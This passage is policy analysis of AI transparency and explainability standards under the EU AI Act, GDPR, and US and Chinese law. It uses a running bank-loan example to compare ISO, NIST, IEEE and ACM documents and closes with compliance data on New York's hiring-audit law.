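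Separating these responsibilities should prevent the person who wants to release a model from being the only one to judge whether it is safe. Banks have long organised risk management in a similar way, and the Commission's report compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

Commitment 8 also requires providers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This matters because a chief risk officer without computing power can't test a large model. A further measure requires a healthy risk culture, which is much harder for an outsider to check.

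The European Commission published the report in October 2026, more than a year after the code, and found that the allocation of responsibilities needed more clarification than any other part of Commitment 8. The report gives providers a checklist for allocating them, but a company that completed every item would still have assigned responsibility only for systemic risks. If its language model misread a single loan file at the bank, Commitment 8 would not require any of the four people to answer to the applicant.

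## Which standards have legal force, and who writes them?

A standard changes the legal position of the bank or its software supplier only if a law gives it that effect. The EU has a formal procedure for this, in which the Commission requests a standard, a committee drafts it, and the Commission assesses the result and cites the standard in the Official Journal. Of the standards for the AI Act, only EN 18286, on quality management, has been cited there.

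### From request to presumption

EU product law has worked this way since 1985, and Regulation 1025/2012 now governs the procedure. In February 2026, the European Commission described how the procedure applies to AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a first request for standards in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and an amended one in 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for these standards: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

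Experts join the drafting committee, JTC 21, through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers but do not draft or vote. Seven officials had registered by the time of the reply, five of them from the unit that supervises the act's implementation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

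The Commission makes its final assessment using a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. That last criterion suits a logging standard much better than EN 18286, which covers how a company manages itself. The Commission cited EN 18286 anyway, presumably because the AI Act requires a quality management system. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, five days after the standard took effect as a harmonised standard.

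Citation creates the presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof. Suppose an authority suspects that the bank's supplier manages quality badly. If the supplier follows EN 18286, the authority has to prove that the supplier is breaking the law, whereas a supplier that uses its own methods has to show that they meet the act's requirements. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that an annex to each cited standard maps to its clauses. EN 18286 deals with quality management, so following it would not help a supplier whose model kept inadequate logs.

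Harmonised standards are voluntary. In a letter of September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman says that in practice they can be the only way for a company to demonstrate compliance.

The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the AI Act if CEN-CENELEC delivers an inadequate standard. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October, as the European Parliament notes, and referred providers to the code of practice instead.

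### Fixed dates and late standards

After CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines of April and August 2025, legislators passed Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. The Parliament's timeline dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, but the official text dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The Parliament's record of the vote also gives 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

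The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, including creditworthiness checks. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own EU safety rules.

These dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If prEN 18229-2, the draft on transparency, is still unfinished in December 2027, the bank's supplier will have to comply with the law without a presumption of conformity. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the enquiry on prEN 18229-2 would have to open by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite the standard in time. The committee could save some weeks by skipping the formal vote, which EN 18286 went through.

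Many lending models may stay exempt from the rules for longer. The European Union exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant date until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so if the supplier sold its model to one bank in November 2027, another bank could buy an identical copy in 2029 and it would still be exempt. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining a model on new loan records counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, but there is no final deadline for systems used by private lenders.

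### Five duties and the people they serve

CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for only three of the five AI Act articles that deal most directly with transparency, explanation and oversight.

| Article | Duty | Supporting document | Applies to the bank's case from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | prEN 18229-1 (**draft**) | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | The provider makes the system understandable to the deployer and supplies instructions | prEN 18229-2 (**draft**) | 2 December 2027 |
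| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively | prEN 18229-3 (**draft**) | 2 December 2027 |
| 50 | People learn when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content | Voluntary code on generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | The deployer explains a decision to the person it affects | None requested | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. prEN 18229-2 has to define "sufficiently" in terms an assessor can check. The committee could require error rates for each group of loan applicants, for instance, or add little to the article's own list.

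Article 13 protects the bank, which needs to understand the system it has bought, but gives the applicant no direct protection. The instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A supplier whose neural network lacks this ability might therefore comply by omitting the description.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 12 similarly requires providers to build a logging capability into the product. Technical committees are well suited to writing standards for both because testers can check such capabilities, for example whether a stop button works.

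Article 50 concerns disclosure to the public. The provider of a chatbot on the bank's website must make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Providers whose generators were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Article 50 does not cover a lending model that sends a score to a loan officer.

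ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the code of practice planned for this article as voluntary, intended to encourage consistent marking and guide deployers on disclosure. Following a code gives no presumption of conformity. The 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through an implementing act, partly because their legal effect is limited.

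Article 86 comes closest to what a refused applicant needs. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must provide the explanation, even though it may depend on its supplier for the information.

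It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the postponement covers three sections of the act's Chapter III and Article 86 is in another chapter. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. Enforcement may also be weak. Breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers, and of Article 50, can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 86 is not on the act's list of breaches with that maximum, so the penalty for refusing to explain a decision depends on national law.

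### An older right to information

Applicants already have a similar right under the GDPR. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. For years lawyers disputed whether that meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice set a fairly demanding standard for explaining automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every computing step would not meet this requirement.

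Because of the words "actually applied", the bank's letter would probably not satisfy the GDPR if it cited only debts when the decision had rested on the postcode. The same letter could pass as a justification under ISO/IEC TS 6254. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

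Companies can't refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law can't replace that weighing with a general rule that excludes access.

The GDPR right mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means, a limit that Article 86 lacks. A bank might therefore argue that its loan officers make the decisions. An earlier judgment, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), weakens that argument by treating a credit score as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An officer who spends 40 seconds on a file before confirming a refusal has probably drawn strongly on the score. If the officer studies the file for an hour and sometimes overrules the model, the applicant might have to rely on Article 86 instead.

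Regulation 2026/1744 does not change this right. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, except for two articles that allow certain uses of personal data. One of these, the new Article 4a, lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The bank could use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and it would have to restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The article allows deployers to run such tests but does not require them to. A separate package, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR itself, including the wording of its rules on automated decisions.

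### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of the presumption of conformity. NIST's AI documents are voluntary and have legal effect only when a law refers to them. For example, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

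California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law lets developers choose which standards to use, but makes their choice public. Another California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

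The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is much older than these state laws, would help someone refused a loan by an American bank, while none of the state laws would. It requires lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. Congress added this requirement in 1976. For decades before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, American loan applicants had a clearer right to reasons than Europeans did.

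In China a standard can be binding in itself. Since September 2025, rules from the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies have required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Services must add labels that people can notice and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how to label content. For example, the height of a label's text on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side.

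An inspector can measure the size of a label on AI-generated content with a ruler, whereas deciding whether a system is "sufficiently transparent" requires judgement. A label is easier to specify than an explanation, but it shows only that AI produced the content. A Chinese applicant who was refused a loan would turn to the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which lets people request an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them.

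### Paying to read the rules

Chinese law requires the government to publish mandatory standards free of charge. European standards bodies are private organisations that own the copyright in their standards and sell them. Charging for standards was easier to defend when they were purely voluntary. In 2016, the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law, which raised the question of why people should have to pay to read them.

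Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled in their favour, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure based on the rule of law and free access to the law.

The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but says a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal. On this reading, anyone should be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission, while the judgment does not cover prEN 18229-2. The reading is legally coherent, since an uncited standard gives nobody a presumption of conformity. It also means the right of access begins too late for people to influence the text. They can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee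 has made most of its choices.

The European logging draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements. The 2024 judgment did not clearly settle whether the Commission would also have to disclose an international standard that a cited standard depends on.

### The complaint about JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted public access to the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the clients of its consultants, and its minutes and working documents. It also asked for a better balance of interests, and for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

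The Commission replied that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Under CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes are not to reveal the identity or employer of anyone else who took part. The Commission also argued that it would have to refuse requests for preparatory documents, including minutes, because disclosing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

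The two sides also disagree about who dominates the committee. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the 143 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cited a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both could be right if some consultants described themselves as independent, or if company staff were less likely to answer. Outsiders can't check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

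Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, focused increasingly on openness. The Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, states that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission had treated the judgment as ruling this out.

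The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions, which the Commission does not have to follow.

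### Should experts decide?

The Commission's main argument for expert committees is that someone has to decide how precise a time stamp must be and which tests show that a model is robust, and engineers who build such systems know what is feasible. Companies will also be the main users of the standards. The rules for the Commission's expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The committee would then lose much of the knowledge it needs.

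This is a good argument against banning company experts but a weak one against naming them. The bank's supplier could still send an engineer to JTC 21 if the public knew about it. CEN-CENELEC may have a stronger case for protecting its drafts, since it sells the finished text, but publishing a list of the experts' employers would hardly reduce those sales.

Companies share the committee with other groups. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standardisation. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality and risk management, and ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads the one on inclusiveness. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, also takes part. But their resources are small. ETUC's operating grant averages €366,000 a year and has to cover every subject on which CEN and CENELEC write standards.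 The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

The argument against leaving fundamental rights to such committees is that their decisions aren't purely technical. Anjinho noted in the opening letter that the AI standards also involve "broader discretionary choices". For example, how long the bank should keep its logs is partly an engineering question, because storage costs money, but limiting how many more good borrowers it may refuse in one group than in another requires a judgment about fairness. The Parliament can object to a finished standard but can't amend it.

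The Commission's review is the main safeguard, and it works best where the law is precise. An official can easily check whether a logging standard covers each purpose in Article 12. Judging whether a standard makes systems "sufficiently" transparent is much harder because the act doesn't say how much is sufficient, so the committee in effect decides what the law means. Legislators could reduce this problem by settling contested questions themselves, such as which groups' error rates a provider must disclose, and leaving the methods of measurement to the experts.

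The Commission has also proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 Standardisation Regulation. According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the proposal includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness and measures to make standards more accessible. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late to change how JTC 21 writes prEN 18229-2.

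## Where do the standards agree and where do they diverge?

Most of the European standards are still unfinished, so a bank preparing for the AI Act has to combine documents from several bodies. These documents often use the same words for different things. ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), acknowledges in its introduction "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field.

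### Same words, different meanings

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), provides the shared vocabulary for the international standards. It defines transparency as communicating "appropriate information" about a system to "relevant stakeholders". The IEEE 7001 draft is stricter because it requires the information to be "honest" and relevant to the causes of what the system did. The ISO/IEC definition does not explicitly require the information to be true, although misleading information would hardly count as appropriate.

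ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, uses "transparency" in yet another sense. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the standard treats a system as low in transparency if outsiders find its internal workings hard to inspect. A well-documented neural network on a supplier's servers could therefore be transparent under a different ISO/IEC standard but not very transparent under this one.

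The definitions of explainability differ more. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, gives the ISO definition of the time as a system's ability to "express important factors" behind its results in a way people can understand. In TS 6254, ISO/IEC kept the 2022 definition of transparency but redefined explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The IEEE draft defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are accessible to "non-expert stakeholders".

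Suppose the bank uses a scorecard that only three of its analysts may see, and the software returns only a total. The analysts can work out by hand why the bank refused any applicant, so the scorecard is explainable to them under TS 6254. A note to that definition confirms that a system need not produce explanations if people can interpret it directly. The scorecard is hardly explainable under the IEEE draft, because neither loan officers nor applicants can see how it works. Whether it is explainable under the 2022 vocabulary is unclear, because the software doesn't express the factors itself and an analyst has to look them up.

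The definitions also differ on whether an explanation must give the actual reasons for a decision. TS 6254 allows a justification that played no part in the decision, while NIST, IEEE and ACM all expect the real reasons.

AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* records that, when ISO/IEC TS 6254 was at an early stage, participants wanted explainability to mean that a system can "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior", and transparency to require "faithful" information. The definitions that TS 6254 eventually used include neither "correctly" nor "faithful". One possible reason is that nobody can yet measure fidelity reliably, so a definition that depended on it would have been hard to apply.

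Interpretability is the least settled of the three terms. The vocabulary standard has separate clauses on explainability and transparency but none on interpretability. TS 6254 has the word in its title but uses explainability as the umbrella term. It reserves "intrinsic interpretability" for models that hold their decision process in an intelligible form. In the NIST report, Phillips and colleagues list interpretability beside explainability but define only explanation, output and process. Baeza-Yates and Matthews use interpretability to refer to the procedures an algorithm follows.

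These differences could easily cause a dispute. If the bank's contract required an "interpretable" model, the bank, following TS 6254, would expect something like a scorecard. The supplier could deliver a neural network with a good description of its procedures and argue that this met ACM's definition. A contract should therefore specify whose definition it uses.

### How common is the common core?

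Five demands recur across the documents, though none appears in all of them: information suited to its audience, documentation throughout a system's life, stated limits of use, traceable records, and a named responsible party.

The standards come closest to agreeing that information should suit its audience. TS 6254 includes this in its definition of explainability, NIST makes it one of its four principles, and IEEE 7001 bases its five groups on it. IEEE 7003 has organisations write different documents for different readers. ACM's 2022 statement is weaker here. It says stakeholders should understand the trade-offs between a system's benefits and harms, but its principle on explanations does not mention adapting them to the reader. The logging drafts mainly concern authorities and companies, which can be expected to handle technical records.

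Limits of use appear almost as often, either as written statements or as safeguards that operate while the system runs, and a bank could easily have the first without the second. ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency taxonomy, lists recommended and precluded uses, so a supplier could write "for personal loans only" in the documentation. Under NIST's principle of knowledge limits, the model itself should detect a business loan and not score it. Under a similar provision in ACM's statement, systems should indicate their confidence in each output and people should intervene when it is low.

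Most of the texts also call for documentation throughout a system's life. ACM's principles include a log of errors found and fixed, IEEE 7003 has the bias profile, and both ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 require an organisation to maintain up-to-date documents. TS 6254 covers a system from inception to retirement, but mainly to identify when explanations are useful. Phillips and colleagues exclude a system's use during deployment from their principles.

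Traceable records are less common. The logging drafts are entirely about them, and ACM's statement and IEEE's levels for investigators include them. ISO/IEC 42001 includes them as a control that an organisation can leave out if it justifies doing so. NIST's four principles don't cover records, so a bank could give an accurate explanation and have no way to check it nine months later.

Naming a responsible party is the least common requirement. The two management standards and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework call for organisations to assign roles. ACM's statement holds the institution responsible but doesn't require it to name anyone. The IEEE definition of transparency mentions designers only as a source of information, and NIST's four principles assign no responsibility.

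In general, the documents about explanation contain little about responsibility, and those about responsibility don't require explanations of individual decisions. ACM's statement covers both, but mostly as advice. The bank would need at least one document of each type.

### The main differences

| Document | Object | Who receives the information | Requirement or advice | Levels or thresholds | Who verifies | Remedy for the applicant | Free to read |
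|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM statement (2022) | System and the organisation using it | Stakeholders, auditors, the public | Mostly advice | Recommends impact tiers but defines none | Third parties | Redress, if regulators encourage it | Yes |
| NIST IR 8312 (four principles) | System | Whoever the explanation is for | Advice | None | Not specified | None | Yes |
| IEEE 7001 | System | Five groups | Requirements, at levels the company chooses | Levels 0 to 5 | An assessor | None | Yes |
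| ISO/IEC 12792 | System, model, dataset and context | Any stakeholder | Taxonomy, with no duty to disclose | None | Not specified | None | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Model or system | Any given audience | Guidance | None | Not specified | None | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Mainly managers and auditors | Requirements | None | Internal auditors; a certifier if hired | None | No |
| EN 18286 | Provider | Auditors and authorities | Requirements | None | Auditors, notified bodies, authorities | Complaint to the supplier | Sold, but the public can request it from the Commission |
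| prEN 18229-1, logging (**draft**) | System | Provider, deployer, authorities | Requirements | Traceability levels | Provider or outside assessor | None | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Organisation | Mainly the organisation itself | Advice | None | Nobody by right | Recommends a way to appeal | Yes |

Standards differ in what they count as a risk, depending on what they aim to protect. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, while the AI Act focuses on risks to individuals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) traces this difference to ISO's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which it calls incompatible with the act's definition.

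Suppose wrongly refusing a good borrower costs the bank €300 in lost profit, while wrongly approving a bad one costs it €5,000. Measured against the bank's objectives, the second mistake is almost 17 times as serious, so the bank has good reason to raise its cut-off. But each good borrower it refuses may pay €2,000 more in interest elsewhere or lose a house, so an assessor who counted harm to people would give refusals far more weight.

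In practice the gap is smaller than the definitions suggest, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of a system's effects on people. Separate guidance on such assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, was published in May 2025, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes it as closer to the EU's aims. A bank could keep both kinds of assessment, but neither standard specifies which one sets the cut-off, so the bank would still have to decide.

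A document's legal effect also depends on whether it contains requirements. According to the JRC brief, a document with only guidance and recommendations can't give a presumption of conformity, which rules out TS 6254 as it stands. Such documents can still gain force indirectly. JRC suggested that ISO/IEC 12792 could be the foundation for the European transparency standard, with concrete requirements added, and it has since become a European standard itself (iTeh Standards, *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025*). If the finished transparency standard required suppliers to disclose certain items in the ISO/IEC 12792 taxonomy, those items would no longer be optional.

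The standards rarely set thresholds. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency, but the company chooses its own targets, and the levels in the logging draft depend on the hazards that the provider identifies. *In Terms of Explainability* cites an analysis that found the AI Act too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability. The unfinished standard described in IEEE's *P2976 XAI* could supply a threshold.

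Verification also depends on what is being assessed. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) used a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to assess a system that recognises emotions in faces. It concluded that neither this assessment nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate amounted to compliance with the AI Act. The catalogue was not a harmonised standard, and the certificate would cover the organisation, not the individual system.

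The table shows that the free documents mostly give advice, while most of those with requirements cost money. IEEE 7001 is an exception, since IEEE offers it through a free-access programme. An applicant can read ACM's statement for free to learn what the bank should ideally do, but has to buy ISO/IEC 42001 to find out what the bank's management system must contain.

### One refused loan under eight documents

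Suppose the bank refuses an applicant on the advice of a supplier's neural network. The network worked as designed, but the credit report belonged to somebody with the same name. The bank's letter correctly gives debt as the reason for the refusal. The documents call for the following:

- ACM's 2022 statement: the bank should record the data, model and decision so that an auditor can replicate the result. ACM also encourages it to give the applicant a reason. It would fall short if it kept no records, gave a reason that played no part in the decision or blamed the supplier.
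- NIST's four principles: the applicant should receive a reason that they can understand and that is true of the system. An unreadable or false reason would be a failure. The letter about debt passes, because it describes the calculation correctly.
- IEEE 7001: the bank provides the features for the levels it claims, such as a manual for loan officers or a log for investigators. It fails if an assessor can't find one of them. A bank that claims no level for applicants has nothing to show them.
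- TS 6254: the bank can use the catalogue to choose an explanation for the applicant, but it doesn't have to produce anything. A letter that the applicant couldn't understand would fall outside the definition of an explanation without breaching a requirement.
- prEN 18229-1: the supplier provides a system whose logs let it or an authority check that the system ran as marketed. Missing logs would be a failure, but a wrong refusal would not.
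- ISO/IEC 42001: the bank shows auditors its risk and impact assessments and its assigned roles. The 2024 survey of evaluation criteria adds documents on the type of algorithm and on the model's training, evaluation and refinement. Skipping a required assessment would be a failure.
- EN 18286: the supplier shows auditors and authorities its quality documents. If the bank forwards a complaint from the applicant, the supplier has to handle it. Leaving the cause of a confirmed fault in place would be a failure.
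- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: the bank should give the applicant a way to appeal and use the outcome to evaluate the system. Having no appeals process would fall short of the advice, with no consequence.

The two finished standards on bias would add little because they concern differences between groups, and one person's mixed-up file may not show up in any group's results.

The bank and its supplier could meet every requirement on this list and the applicant's refusal could still stand. The logs would show that the system ran as intended, and the auditors would find the right procedures in place. Only ACM's statement and NIST's framework describe a way for the applicant to have the bank's decision reopened, and both are voluntary. EN 18286 covers complaints, but they go to the supplier. The supplier can fix its product but can't grant the loan.

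The documents work much better together. An accurate letter would lead the applicant to question the debt figure, an appeals desk would receive the complaint, and the bank could settle it by checking a log of whose report the system used. The bank could correct the mistake within days, but only if it chose to adopt the documents' voluntary parts.

### Real conflicts and differences of scope

Most of the differences in the table aren't conflicts, because following one document in full wouldn't prevent the bank from following the other. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require reasons for a refusal and TS 6254 does not assign responsibility for one, but a bank can use both. Differences in who receives the information aren't conflicts either. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that Article 13 of the AI Act covers what providers owe deployers,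 and that the duties to affected people are separate. A supplier can write instructions for the bank while the bank writes letters to applicants.

Keeping logs conflicts with privacy. Winfield and colleagues avoid the problem in the hospital vacuum cleaner example by specifying that the log will contain no personal data. The bank can't do that, because the applicant's case depends on whose debts the model used. Investigators benefit when such data is kept for years, but data protection law allows storage only for as long as a purpose requires. Restricting who can read the log reduces the risk but doesn't settle when to delete it. If the bank deletes logs early, the evidence may be gone before the applicant complains, but keeping them for ten years means holding sensitive files on thousands of people who will never complain.

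Disclosure conflicts with trade secrets in a less obvious way. Phillips and colleagues note that counterfactual explanations need not reveal a system's inner workings, which helps to protect intellectual property. They also warn that several explanations together could expose what one would not. A simple case shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the bank's scorecard uses only income and debt, and approves anyone whose monthly debt payments are no higher than a limit that rises in a straight line with income. One refused applicant earns €2,500 a month and learns that their limit was €600. Another earns €3,000 and learns that theirs was €800. The limit rises by €200 for each €500 of income, so anyone who sees both letters can write down the whole rule:

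limit = 600 + 0.4 × (income − 2,500)

A straight-line rule with ten features would usually take ten such letters. A neural network would take many more because its boundary between approval and refusal is curved. The risk is therefore greatest for the simple models that are easiest to explain.

The standards differ on how far confidentiality can limit disclosure. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has a note that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 12792 has a clause on constraints on disclosure. Under ACM's statement, trade secrets can justify allowing only qualified people to have access, but not limiting third-party scrutiny. If a supplier refused to let an independent auditor test its model, the supplier could cite the ISO/IEC documents and the auditor could cite ACM's statement. A sensible compromise would be to let the auditor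 submit test applications under a confidentiality agreement, without seeing the source code.

Security creates a similar problem. Winfield and colleagues observe that a lack of transparency is often its first line of defence. If the bank published the exact signs its software uses to flag possible fraud, fraudsters would avoid them. But the bank can reveal that it encrypts applicants' files, and which departments can read them, without making the files easier to steal.

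### What crosswalks leave out

A crosswalk is a table that pairs the parts of one document with the matching parts of another. A bank with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could use the crosswalk on NIST's website to see which parts of the AI Risk Management Framework it has probably already covered.

The crosswalk's rows pair outcomes in the NIST framework with clause titles from the final draft of the ISO/IEC standard, but don't indicate how closely they match. One outcome is that an organisation has a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems. The crosswalk pairs it with five entries on documenting resources, including data, tools, computing systems and people. Judging by those titles, the bank could document every resource behind its lending model and still have no list of its AI systems. A chatbot that one branch had installed on its own might then be left out of both the inventory and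 the risk assessment.

Other crosswalks are less detailed. The one between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to AI risk management, matches the whole "govern" function to a list of clauses. One of these clauses, on understanding the organisation and its context, also appears under "map". The crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42005, which uses a draft of that standard, pairs NIST's outcome on accountability structures with clauses on allocating responsibilities and approving assessments. ISO/IEC 42005 covers only impact assessments, while the NIST outcome covers AI risks in general, and the pairing doesn't show this difference.

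NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* requires a listed crosswalk to accurately reflect the contents of NIST's framework, but does not require the same accuracy about the other document. It also requires the other document to be free to use online, yet it lists crosswalks to ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005, which ISO sells. A reader who wants to check one of these pairings may have to buy the standard first.

Similar titles can also hide differences in who benefits. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which compares ISO/IEC 42001 with a testing framework from Singapore, matches the ISO/IEC controls on roles and on "reporting of concerns" mainly to accountability items. A bank might satisfy the control on reporting concerns with a channel for its own staff. A reader who saw only the match could assume that applicants the bank had refused also had a way to complain.

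Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) uses a better method to compare ISO/IEC 42001 with a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. It labels the type of each relationship, including "no relationship" where the catalogue has no equivalent. The method comes from NIST itself, as the title indicates. If NIST's own crosswalks used such labels, the bank would at least know which pairings to check.

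Nobody appears to have completed a systematic comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists this comparison as a direction for future research. Without one, a bank with a certificate can't look up how much of the act it has already covered.

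## Do organisations do what the standards ask?

Few AI standards require an organisation to tell outsiders whether it follows them, so evidence on compliance is scarce. Researchers know most about compliance with New York City's law on bias audits for hiring tools. They also have figures on disclosure by British government departments and by the companies that build the largest AI models.

### Hiring tools in New York

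The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", which score or sort people for jobs and promotions. It took effect in July 2023 after two delays. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. Candidates can ask for an alternative, but the employer must offer one only if another law requires it.

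The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose the bank screens applicants for jobs at its New York branch, and 55% of men but 44% of women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.80. Even if it were 0.50, Local Law 144 would let the bank keep using the tool as long as it published the figure, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

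Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how many employers had published these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
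|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
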